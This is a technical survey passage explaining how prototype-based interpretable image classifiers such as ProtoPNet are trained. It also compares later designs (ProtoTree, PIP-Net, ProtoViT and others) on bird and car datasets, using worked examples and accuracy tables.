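Chen and colleagues give an example with a red-bellied woodpecker. The best match was the head, whose similarity score of 6.499, multiplied by a weight of 1.180, gave 7.669 points. The wing added 4.950 and a third prototype 4.310. The total for the red-bellied woodpecker was 32.736, compared with 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The three matches displayed account for only about half of the winning total, so the reader doesn't see the rest of the evidence for the species.

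### Learning the patches

Training has three stages, which can be repeated. The first adjusts the backbone, the two added layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer stays fixed. In that layer, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these weights, the sparrow in the example would score about 3.25 for clay-coloured and 0.69 for Brewer's, because each species' score drops by half a point for every point of similarity to the other's prototypes. Because the weights are fixed, the network can improve only by learning features that put patches near the right prototypes.

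This stage reduces the classification error plus a weighted sum of two further losses. For a training image $\mathbf{x}_i$ of class $y_i$, let $\mathbf{z}$ run over the patches of its feature map, and let $P_{y_i}$ be the set of prototypes that belong to its class:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\mathbf{p}_j\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{\mathbf{z}}\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2$$

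$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\mathbf{p}_j\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{\mathbf{z}}\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2$$

The clustering loss encourages each image to have at least one patch close to some prototype of its own class. The separation loss has a minus sign, so reducing it pushes every patch of the image away from the prototypes of other classes. If the photograph in the example were a training image of a clay-coloured sparrow, its nearest prototype of its own class and its nearest prototype of another class, the Brewer's wing, would both be at a squared distance of 0.1. The clustering loss would pull the clay-coloured prototype closer, and the separation loss would push the Brewer's wing away. Over many images, this discourages prototypes of parts that two species share and favours prototypes of parts that differ.

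The clustering loss is Li's $R_2$, applied to patches and restricted to prototypes of the correct class. ProtoPNet's final version has no counterpart to $R_1$ because its second stage enforces the same requirement exactly.

### Projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that may be close to many patches but equal to none. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch from the training images of its class. Stanford Cars has about 42 training photographs per class, and each has 49 patches, so the program searches about 2,000 patches for every prototype. Chen and colleagues point out that this search has the same time complexity as a forward pass through a standard network, so projection adds little to training time.

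The program can then show the photograph that each prototype came from. To mark the patch, it draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the pixels in the top 5% of the prototype's enlarged activation map, and uses the area inside as the picture of the prototype. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the rectangle covers at least 2,500 pixels, roughly a 50 by 50 square, however small the part is. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) disputes that such rectangles show the right place.

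Moving the prototypes changes the similarity scores and could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove a condition under which it does not. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For one prototype, let $\mathbf{z}$ be the image's nearest patch and $d$ the distance between them, and suppose that projection moves the prototype by a distance $r$. The theorem assumes that:

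- $\mathbf{z}$ is still the nearest patch after the move;
- every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$, and the weights are 1 within a class and 0 between classes;
- for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every prototype of the correct class has $d \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$ and $r \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,d$;
- every prototype of a wrong class has $r \le \theta d - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.

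Under these assumptions, the correct class can lose at most

$$\Delta = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

points, and no wrong class can gain more than $\Delta$. If the winner led by at least $2\Delta$, it still wins.

The bound for the correct class takes only a few steps. The new distance $d'$ is at most $d + r$, and therefore at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,d$. The loss in similarity for one prototype is

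$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d'^2+1} + \log\frac{d'^2+\varepsilon}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

In the first term, the numerator is at most $2-\delta$ and the denominator is at least 1. The second term is at most $\log(1+\delta)$, because $d'^2$ is at most $(1+\delta)d^2$. Adding the two bounds over the $m'$ prototypes of the class gives $\Delta$.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Even when $\delta$ approaches zero and the prototypes hardly move, $\Delta$ falls only to $m'\log 2$. With ten prototypes per class, the winner needs a lead of at least 13.9 points, and up to 16.2 for some values of $\delta$. The woodpecker led by 15.9, so even that confident decision might barely qualify, and its weights were not exactly 1 and 0. With two prototypes per class, the sparrow in the worked example would need a lead of 2.8 but would have about 1.7. Many predictions outside the guarantee surely survive projection too,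 but confirming this requires measuring accuracy before and after.

### Fitting the last layer

In the third stage, the program adjusts only the last layer's weights, keeping the backbone and prototypes fixed. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute value of each weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty drives most of these weights from −0.5 towards zero. It does not apply to weights between a prototype and its own class, so the weight for the woodpecker's head prototype could reach 1.180.

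The purpose is to remove reasoning by elimination. With a weight of −0.5, the network identifies one sparrow partly by its lack of resemblance to another, which is harder for a person to check than a resemblance. With 200 species and ten prototypes each, 1,990 of the 2,000 prototypes could count against any given species. When those weights are close to zero, the explanation for a class needs only its own ten prototypes.

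With everything else fixed, this is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Chen and colleagues found that this stage also improves accuracy. It cannot change what any prototype looks like.

### Accuracy on birds and cars in 2019

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with six backbones and compared each with the same backbone without prototypes. Both versions used the same cropped and augmented bird photographs. The reported accuracies are averages over three runs.

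| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes improved accuracy for the two older VGG networks and reduced it for the other four. Chen and colleagues describe the results as comparable, which is fair for DenseNet-121, but the error rate for ResNet-152 rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, almost a fifth more mistakes. That is a real drawback, though a small one for a user who needs to see the basis of each decision.

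Adding the class scores of several ProtoPNets raises accuracy. A combination of the VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 models reached 84.8% on cropped bird images, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong network with no built-in explanation. The combined model still scores each class by adding up points for prototypes, but each explanation includes three times as many prototypes. The comparison with B-CNN also favors the combined model, because combining ordinary networks usually raises their accuracy too.

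Cropping the photographs makes the network more accurate. On full photographs, the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 versions reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accuracy, 4 to 6 points below their results on cropped ones. Combining the three raised accuracy on full photographs to 80.8%, still below the 86.5% of the best network in the comparison.

On Stanford Cars, Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of that of the same backbones without prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees* lists 86.1% for the ResNet-34 version. A combination of three models reached 91.4%, about the same as B-CNN's 91.3% and slightly below 92.8%, the best result Chen and colleagues cite.

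Later work has surpassed these figures. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reached 93.8% on cars with a later design that also combined three models. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) used the original ProtoPNet but measured similarity with angles instead of distances and tuned the training settings more carefully, achieving state-of-the-art accuracy among prototype networks. Some of the gap in 2019 therefore probably came from the similarity measure and the settings rather than from classifying by prototypes.

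### How training goes wrong

Training can easily produce duplicate prototypes. The clustering loss is low as long as one prototype of the class is close to the image, and neither it nor the separation loss pushes the ten prototypes of a class apart. Several may converge on the head, much as the car prototypes converged when Li and colleagues removed $R_2$. If two of them have the same nearest training patch, projection makes them identical, and the same exemplar appears twice in the explanation.

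Duplicate prototypes distort the points as well as wasting space. Suppose the Brewer's sparrow in the worked example had a second copy of its wing prototype with the same weight. It would gain another 2.40 points, for a total of 5.56, and win because its wing was counted twice. The last-layer fit can correct for this by reducing the weights. But the two copies always have the same similarity score, so any split of the same total weight between them gives the same predictions, and the points for either copy mean little by themselves. Computing the distances between each class's prototypes after projection reveals exact copies, which have a distance of zero, and near copies, which have a very small one.

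Prototypes can also end up representing background, because the training labels give the bird's species but not its location. A person can often recognize such a prototype from its exemplar, but inspecting 2,000 of them after every training run is tedious. Chen and colleagues observed that a prototype whose nearest training patches come from several classes usually represents background, and they remove such prototypes automatically.

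Wang and colleagues measured how common these prototypes are in a VGG-19 ProtoPNet trained on cropped bird images. They tested each prototype by its six nearest training patches, with a threshold of three patches from the prototype's own class. This removed 666 prototypes, about a third if the model had the usual 2,000. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, then recovered to 78.0% after they refitted the last layer. The discarded prototypes had therefore contributed to the class scores, although the network could do almost as well without them.

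The pruning test is only a rough way to detect background, because it doesn't use the bird's location. It would discard a prototype of a wing that two sparrow species share, and it would keep a patch of sea if only one species in the collection appears over water. Background prototypes are less of a problem with cropped photographs of cars, because the car fills most of the frame. Wang and colleagues rarely found background among their own model's prototypes for these photographs.

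Accuracy lost at projection appears as a drop between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. It happens when prototypes lie far from any real patch and have to move a long way. The clustering loss does not prevent this, because it pulls only the prototype nearest to each image. A prototype that is never the nearest gets no pull from that loss and can drift, which $R_1$ would have prevented. Measuring how far each prototype moves at projection identifies the ones responsible for the drop. Another useful check is whether images are, on average, closer to their own class's prototypes than to those of other classes, which Chen and colleagues make a condition for ending training.

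Refitting the last layer may recover some of the lost accuracy, but a prototype taken from a patch of foliage will still show foliage. Replacing that patch with a better one usually requires going back to the first stage. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe this as the main practical difficulty with ProtoPNets: users can easily see the flaws, but the retraining needed to fix them is slow and difficult.

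## Choosing the number, arrangement and source of the prototypes

Retraining a flawed ProtoPNet is slow, so choosing the design carefully before training saves time. ProtoPNet gives each class ten prototypes of its own, adds up their weighted similarity scores, and takes its patches from a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Later designs change one or more of these choices, usually to shorten the explanation or to stop several prototypes from representing the same thing.

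The accuracies below are for CUB-200-2011 (birds) and Stanford Cars unless otherwise stated. The designs often differ in backbone or cropping, and when they do, a difference in accuracy between them means little.

### A tree of comparisons

A ProtoPNet for birds compares every photograph with 2,000 prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* presents ProtoTree, which arranges about 200 prototypes in a decision tree. A typical answer depends on only eight of them.

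Each internal node of the tree holds one prototype. Node $n$ finds the patch $\mathbf{z}^*$ nearest to its prototype $\mathbf{p}_n$ and turns the distance into a probability of going right:

$$p_{\text{right}} = \exp(-\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{p}_n \rVert)$$

The remaining probability goes left. Each leaf holds a distribution over the classes. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the prediction is the average of the leaves' distributions, weighted by those products.

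Suppose the root's prototype is a striped head and the prototype at the node to its right is a wing bar. In a new photograph, the patches nearest to these prototypes are at distances of 0.1 and 1.2. The probability of going right is 0.90 at the root and 0.30 at the second node. The leaf for "striped head, no wing bar" gets 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, the leaf for both features gets 0.27, and the left side of the tree gets the remaining 0.10.

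A prototype tree can use the absence of a feature, such as a wing bar, as evidence. ProtoPNet's last training stage is meant to remove this kind of reasoning. In a tree, it reduces the number of prototypes needed, because one comparison can separate two groups of species. But when the evidence is a missing wing bar, the reader has no matching patch to look at.

A tree of height $h$ starts with $2^h - 1$ prototypes, which is 511 for birds ($h = 9$) and 2,047 for cars ($h = 11$). Training reduces only the ordinary classification error, with no clustering or separation loss. The leaves' class distributions have their own update rule because learning them by gradient descent gave worse results. For each training image, the rule adds to a leaf's score for the correct class in proportion to the leaf's share of the probability that the tree gave that class.

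By the end of training, most leaves hold either a single class or nearly equal probabilities for all of them. The program prunes the uninformative leaves, along with the prototypes that lead only to them. This removes about 60% of the bird prototypes and 90% of the car prototypes, leaving 202 and 195 respectively, and changes accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. Projection also barely changes accuracy, because the bird prototypes are already an average of 0.002 from a real patch. They are probably this close because the formula lets a node send an image to the right with high probability only if some patch lies almost exactly on its prototype.

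A reader can also follow the single path to the most probable leaf instead of computing the weighted average. This gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of the bird test images. The paths averaged 8.3 comparisons and never exceeded nine.

ProtoTree reached 82.2% on birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but it started from a stronger backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist (a collection of plant and animal photographs) rather than ProtoPNet's ResNet-34. On cars, where both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoTree led by only half a point, 86.6% to 86.1%. Averaging five trees raised accuracy to 87.2% on birds and 91.5% on cars, but left up to 45 comparisons to read for each bird.

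The main drawback is that prototypes near the root are sometimes hard to recognise, since a single patch has to divide all the species into two groups. Relying on background is also riskier in a tree. One node separated gray catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs were usually surrounded by sky or water. A leaf prototype adds only a little to a sum in ProtoPNet, but it can determine the species when a tree follows a single path.

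### A scoring sheet with no negative points

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues start from a different problem, that a single prototype can match things people see as unrelated. In their toy example, a network has to separate drawings of happy children from drawings of sad ones, and the children are happy whenever the picture contains a sun or a dog. One prototype that matches both suns and dogs is enough to solve the task, but a person shown a sun as its exemplar would not guess that it also matches dogs.

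Class labels cannot prevent this, so PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it uses any labels. It stores no prototype vectors. Each channel of the feature map stands for one prototype, and a softmax across the channels at each position makes them compete for the patch. The program makes two altered copies of every training image, using changes that leave them alike to a person. If $\mathbf{z}'_{h,w}$ and $\mathbf{z}''_{h,w}$ are the vectors at the same position in the two copies, the loss is

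$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(\mathbf{z}'_{h,w}\cdot\mathbf{z}''_{h,w}\right)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The loss reaches zero only if both copies of each patch give all their probability to the same prototype. A network could achieve that by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second loss penalises any prototype that is absent from a whole batch of images.

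Training with labels then adds a table of non-negative weights between prototypes and classes. A prototype's presence score is the highest value in its channel, between 0 and 1. The score for a class is the sum of the presence scores, each weighted by that prototype's weight for the class.

To keep the sheet short, training passes each class score $s$ through $\log(s^2+1)$ before the final softmax; this transformation leaves a score of zero unchanged. For raw scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an ordinary softmax gives the second class a probability of 98%, so lowering the other two scores would barely reduce the loss. With the transformation, that probability is only 85%, and removing irrelevant weights can still reduce the loss.

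More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. PIP-Net reached 82.0% accuracy on birds and 86.5% on cars with ResNet-50, and 84.3% and 88.2% with ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional backbone. The ConvNeXt-tiny model for birds had 495 prototypes, and an explanation of the predicted class used four of them on average.

The choice of backbone had a larger effect on the prototypes. Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and measured how often they showed the same labelled body part. The average was 0.93 with ConvNeXt-tiny and 0.65 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Pretraining without labels accounts for only part of this, because it alone gave 0.60 and 0.29 respectively.

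Because a scoring sheet can give every class a score near zero, the program can leave an image unclassified. In one test, Nauta and colleagues set the thresholds of the car model so that it accepted 95% of car photographs. It then wrongly accepted 5.6% of photographs of pets and 7.8% of photographs of birds. This test is easier than driving, where a camera would also pick up trailers and diggers, which have wheels and lights like a car's.

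PIP-Net records whether a prototype is present but not how many times it appears, so it cannot distinguish classes that differ only in the number of some part. It also lost more accuracy on less specialised images. On 158 ImageNet classes, it reached 85% accuracy and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%, though Nauta and colleagues had not tuned the settings for that task.

### Letting one match decide

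*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) reduces the explanation to one prototype for each class. The network still stores ten per class, but only the one with the highest similarity score contributes to the class score. For example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross has a similarity of 4.99 to the best albatross prototype and 1.92 to the best western gull prototype. After weighting, these become the complete class scores, 15.89 and 5.11.

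A single patch is not enough to identify many birds, so ProtoSolo also switches from comparing patches to comparing whole channels. Its backbone produces 64 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, and each prototype is one channel, a map of 49 numbers. The network compares each prototype with all 64 channels and keeps the best match. The map covers the whole photograph, but the same bird in another corner of the frame gives a different map. A channel can also respond to several unrelated parts, a problem the explanatory graph was designed to address.

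ProtoSolo reached 74.9% on birds and 89.5% on cars, using ResNet-50 and photographs cropped to the object. In an ablation, accuracy on birds fell from 79.2% to 72.4% when Peng and colleagues counted only the best of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes instead of using the usual sum. Comparing whole maps recovered 2.4 of those 6.8 points. Accuracy on cars did not fall, perhaps because a single grille or headlight often identifies the model, whereas similar sparrows differ only in a combination of features.

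ProtoSolo also omits projection. This is defensible for its design because the trained prototypes were an average of only 0.01 from the nearest real map. Peng and colleagues also defend omitting projection from ProtoPNet, whose accuracy on cars rose from 86.1% to 89.9% without it, which is higher than ProtoSolo's. But ProtoPNet's unprojected prototypes were an average of 1.36 from the nearest patch. At that distance, ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity score of 0.43, compared with 9.21 for an exact match, so the exemplar shown to the reader would be a poor likeness of the prototype used in the decision. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, object to unprojected prototypes because the nearest patch can be arbitrarily far away.

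The saving in reading time is smaller than it looks. Peng and colleagues list PIP-Net as needing 12 prototypes for an explanation, but that number includes the prototypes for every class with any evidence. Explaining only the predicted class takes about five with the same backbone. Going from five to one doesn't seem worthwhile on birds, where it lowers accuracy by seven points.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

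Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, so the total grows with every new class. The model would need fewer prototypes if several species could share one, such as a prototype for a white chest.

ProtoPShare (2021) starts from a trained ProtoPNet and prunes it until classes share prototypes. ProtoPool (2022) gives the classes a common pool from the start and learns which prototypes each class uses, but the designer must fix the size of the pool in advance. ProtoTree and PIP-Net also share prototypes between classes, as a by-product of how they classify images.

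In the comparison by Nauta and colleagues, ProtoPShare reaches 74.7% accuracy on birds with 400 prototypes, and ProtoPool reaches 85.5% with 202. ProtoPool learns to share prototypes during training, whereas ProtoPShare prunes them afterwards. This difference may explain some of ProtoPool's lead, but much of it could come from the backbone's features, since Ma and colleagues list ProtoPool at 80.3% with a DenseNet-161 backbone.

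Sharing can bring back the problem of the sun and the dog. If a small pool has to serve 200 species, each prototype has to be useful for many of them, and one way to achieve that is to match several different things. The measurements fit this account. These are the shares of a prototype's ten best matches that show the same body part, on test images:

| Design | Prototypes for birds | Same body part |
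|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 731 | 0.65 |

Among the first four designs, consistency falls as the number of prototypes falls. But ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the same number of prototypes and very different scores, so the arrangement matters too. PIP-Net does better than ProtoPNet with fewer prototypes, which suggests that classes can safely share prototypes if another part of the training keeps each prototype to a single feature.

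When classes share a prototype, the reader needs the weights as well as the picture to understand the explanation. A match with a white chest, for example, supports every species that uses that prototype.

### Stopping prototypes from settling on the same feature

A class with ten prototypes of its own may get only three or four distinct ones. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a class's ten prototypes represent nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten represent background. ProtoPNet's clustering loss does nothing to prevent this problem, called prototype collapse.

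The simplest remedy is another loss. TesNet (2021) measures similarity by angle and penalises prototypes of the same class that point in similar directions. Ma and colleagues use the same penalty in their own model. For class $l$, put the prototypes in the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{P}^{(l)}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{l}\left\lVert \mathbf{P}^{(l)}\mathbf{P}^{(l)\top} - \mathbf{I}\right\rVert_F^2$$

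where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The entries of $\mathbf{P}^{(l)}\mathbf{P}^{(l)\top}$ are the products of each pair of prototypes. For two prototypes of length 1, the loss is 2 if they are identical, 0.5 if they are at 60 degrees and 0 if they are perpendicular.

With the same DenseNet-161 backbone, TesNet reached 81.5% on birds and 92.6% on cars, compared with 80.1% and 89.5% for ProtoPNet. Some of the improvement may come from TesNet's other changes, such as a loss that keeps the classes apart. The penalty also acts on vectors rather than on locations in the photograph, so two perpendicular prototypes can both match best on the wing if it has two patches with different vectors. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, report that losses of this kind often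 fail to diversify the prototypes.

Lin and Wright's model, DAPL, gives each prototype of a class a different input. A self-attention layer follows the backbone and replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The layer has ten heads, each with its own weights and an output of 16 numbers per position. DAPL compares the first prototype of every class only with the first head's output, the second only with the second's, and so on. If the heads pick up different features, the ten prototypes of a class will differ too.

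The architecture does not force the heads to differ, and Lin and Wright acknowledge that prototypes in separate heads may still converge. They therefore add a contrastive loss, which rewards a head for matching its own prototypes better than those of other heads. They report a coverage score that combines the share of prototypes that land on a labelled part with the share of parts that have a prototype. The score was 0.523 when the loss had a very low weight and 0.600 when it had a moderate one.

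A further loss discourages background prototypes. It measures the share of a prototype's activation that falls outside the bird and penalises the excess over a tolerance. With a tolerance of 30%, a prototype with 40% of its activation on the background has a penalty of 0.1. This requires an outline of the bird in every training image. The results on birds, all with DenseNet-161, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
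|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.13% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| DAPL without outlines | 81.57% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with outlines | 81.69% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

The diversity score is higher when prototypes overlap less and are spread more evenly over the body parts. The attention layer and contrastive loss account for nearly all the gain in accuracy and coverage, but the outlines produce more than half of the gain in diversity. A model built without outlines should therefore get results like those in the middle row.

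Outlines may not help on other images. When Lin and Wright trained DAPL to detect manipulated faces, the outlines lowered coverage from 0.567 to 0.478 and diversity from 0.378 to 0.318. Even on birds, allowing some background helped. Accuracy rose from 80.79% with a background tolerance of 1% to 82.02% with a tolerance of 25%, perhaps because patches at the edge of the bird always include some background.

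### Separating colour from shape

A reader who sees two matching patches may not know what makes them match. For example, the head in the new photograph may have the right shape or only the right colour. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) divides the network in two so that the explanation can show which feature matched.

One branch receives the photograph in greyscale, so it can use only shape and texture. The other receives the colours, but at such low resolution that each grid position is a single pixel, and its layers never combine neighbouring positions, so it cannot recover shapes. For each prototype, both branches produce a map of values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two maps position by position, keeps the highest product, and averages these products for the class.

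If the best head patch scores 0.9 for shape and 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18. The explanation can then show that the head has the right shape but the wrong colour. A patch of sky in the right colour won't help, because both scores must be high at the same position.

LucidPPN also gives its prototypes a fixed order, so that the first prototype of every species might stand for the head and the second for the belly. A separate model, PDiscoNet, divides the training images into parts using only class labels, and a loss ties each prototype to its part. A reader can then compare two species head by head. With 12 parts, the results were:

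| Collection | PIP-Net | LucidPPN |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.3% | 81.5% |
| Cars | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| Dogs | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 95.0% |

Both models used ConvNeXt-tiny. On cars, the greyscale branch alone was as accurate as the whole network (91.7%), which makes sense because the same car model comes in many colours. On birds, colour raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8%. Training encourages the greyscale branch to be as accurate as possible by itself, so these differences measure only what colour adds to shape. A network trained without this objective could rely on colour to a different extent.

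Pach and colleagues measured this reliance on colour by rotating the hues of the bird photographs while keeping their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, and its greyscale branch was unaffected. PIP-Net's explanations show patches of heads and wings, so a reader cannot tell from them how much the model depended on colour.

The separation also helped people predict which of its two leading classes the model would choose. Participants were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN's explanations and 60.0% with PIP-Net's, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Pach and colleagues note that their network cannot separate shape from texture. For vehicles, keeping only the greyscale branch would guarantee that paint colour doesn't affect the answer, but that branch would be useless for traffic lights.

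### Taking the patches from a vision transformer

So far the patches have come from convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a vector called a token, and uses self-attention to update each token with information from all the others. An extra class token summarises the image. Ma and colleagues built a prototype network, ProtoViT, on a vision transformer.

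ProtoViT first subtracts the class token from each patch token, which leaves what is distinctive about that patch. Each prototype consists of up to four pieces, and each piece is a vector of the same length as a token. To match a prototype with an image, ProtoViT finds the piece and token with the highest cosine similarity. It then removes both and looks for the next pair among the tokens adjacent to the last one. The pieces can therefore follow a bent neck or a folded wing, while ProtoPNet's prototypes have one fixed shape.

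The similarity score is the sum of the matched pieces' cosines. Not every feature needs four pieces, so one stage of training drops pieces that differ too much from the rest of their prototype. The program then rescales the sum so that a prototype with fewer pieces can score as highly as one with all four. If three pieces remain and their cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total of 2.4 becomes 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2.

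ProtoViT reached 85.4% accuracy on cropped bird photographs and 91.8% on cars using DeiT-Small, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. The same transformer without prototypes reached 84.3% and 90.1%, although another group trained it. TesNet, the best DenseNet-161 model in the comparison, scored almost four points lower than ProtoViT on birds but slightly higher on cars.

ProtoViT keeps projection, which ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer design, dropped because it reduced accuracy. Each token has its own square of the photograph, so the exemplar boxes can be drawn without enlarging a coarse map. But self-attention mixes information from the whole image into every token, so the box marks the token's position and may not contain everything that influenced its vector. Deep convolutional backbones have the same problem.

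### Finding prototypes in existing features

In all the designs above, the features and the prototypes influence each other during training. A builder can also start from existing features. Zhu and colleagues use DINO, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, whose tokens distinguish object parts quite well.

For each class, their program removes the background tokens and sorts the remaining $N$ into $K$ clusters, one for each prototype. If $S_{ik}$ is the similarity between token $i$ and prototype $k$, and $A_{ik}$ is 1 when the token belongs to that prototype's cluster and 0 otherwise, the program looks for the assignment that maximises

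$$\sum_{i,k} A_{ik}\,S_{ik}$$

Each token must join exactly one cluster, and all the clusters must have about $N/K$ tokens. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its cluster. With 600 tokens and five prototypes, each prototype must represent about 120 tokens, so a class cannot have four prototypes for the same small feature and none for the rest of the bird.

Equal-sized clusters fit body parts imperfectly because the parts differ in size. A wing that covers 40% of the bird would fill two clusters, and a beak of a few tokens would presumably have to share one with the face. But the constraint acts directly on the tokens, so it is stronger than a penalty on the angles between prototypes.

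In the second stage, the prototypes and the original transformer stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights given to the prototypes and some new layers inserted between the original ones. One loss separates the classes, and another pulls each token towards its own prototype and away from the other prototypes of its class. Zhu and colleagues report results comparable with those of the best prototype networks on birds, cars and dogs.

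Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, leave even the classifier as it is. In an ordinary network, each class has a vector of weights $\mathbf{v}$, and the class score is the average over all positions of the product of $\mathbf{v}$ with the patch's vector. Their method splits $\mathbf{v}$ into a few part prototypes that add up to it exactly:

$$\mathbf{v} = \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_1 + \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_2 + \dots + \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_k$$

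The class scores stay the same, so accuracy cannot fall. To find the prototypes, the program takes patches from many images of the class and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to look for $k$ vectors, with no negative entries, that reproduce the patches when added in various amounts. This method tends to find parts because the vectors cannot cancel each other out. The program then scales the $k$ vectors so that their sum is as close as possible to $\mathbf{v}$. Some remainder is almost always left, and the program distributes it among the prototypes while trying to keep their heat maps from changing much.

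As an invented example, let the class vector be $\mathbf{v} = (3, 2, 1)$, and suppose the scaled head and wing prototypes are $(3, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$. The remainder is $(0, 0, 1)$. For a patch with the vector $(1, 2, 2)$, the class vector gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 points. If the remainder is split equally between the prototypes, the head gets 4 points and the wing 5. If it all goes to the head, the head gets 5 and the wing 4. The total is exact in both cases, but the division between head and wing depends on how the remainder is assigned, which the original network does not specify.

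Tan and colleagues applied the method to five backbones on the bird images and also to ImageNet. They report that earlier prototype networks either ran out of memory or lost a lot of accuracy on ImageNet. The method is the obvious choice for a classifier already in use. However, it has no projection step, so the finished prototypes need not equal any real image patch, and it is limited to the features the original training produced.

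### Which figures can be compared

The table lists one reported result for each design. Where there is only one figure, it is for birds.

| Design | What it changes | Main cost | Backbone | Birds / cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2019) | Baseline: ten prototypes per class, weighted sum | Long explanations, duplicates | ResNet-34 | 79.2% / 86.1% |
| ProtoTree (2021) | Tree of about 200 shared prototypes | Unclear prototypes near the root | ResNet-50 | 82.2% / 86.6% |
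| TesNet (2021) | Penalty on prototypes with similar directions | Matches can still overlap in the image | DenseNet-161 | 81.5% / 92.6% |
| ProtoPShare (2021) | Prunes a ProtoPNet so that classes share | Lower accuracy on birds | DenseNet-161 | 74.4% |
| ProtoPool (2022) | Common pool learned during training | Less consistent prototypes | DenseNet-161 | 80.3% / 90.0% |
| PIP-Net (2023) | Short sheet of positive scores, can abstain | Heavy reliance on colour | ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% / 88.2% |
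| LucidPPN (2024) | Separate colour and shape | Needs a second model to find parts | ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.5% / 91.6% |
| ProtoViT (2024) | Transformer features, flexible prototypes | Every token mixes in the whole image | DeiT-Small | 85.4% / 91.8% |
| Post-hoc prototypes (2024) | Splits the weights of a frozen classifier | Credit for each part is not unique | Any with a suitable last layer | Same as the original |
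| ProtoSolo (2025) | One match per class decides | Large loss on birds | ResNet-50 | 74.9% / 89.5% |
| Clustered features (2025) | Equal-sized clusters of DINO tokens | Large parts split, small ones merge | DINO transformer | Comparable with earlier designs |
| DAPL (2026) | One attention head per prototype | Best diversity needs outlines | DenseNet-161 | 81.7% |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable. ProtoTree's bird result benefits from pretraining on photographs of nature, and ProtoPool's differs by five points between two published comparisons. Changing only the backbone in PIP-Net's design raised its bird result by 2.3 points, so smaller gaps between designs with different backbones are weak evidence about the prototypes.

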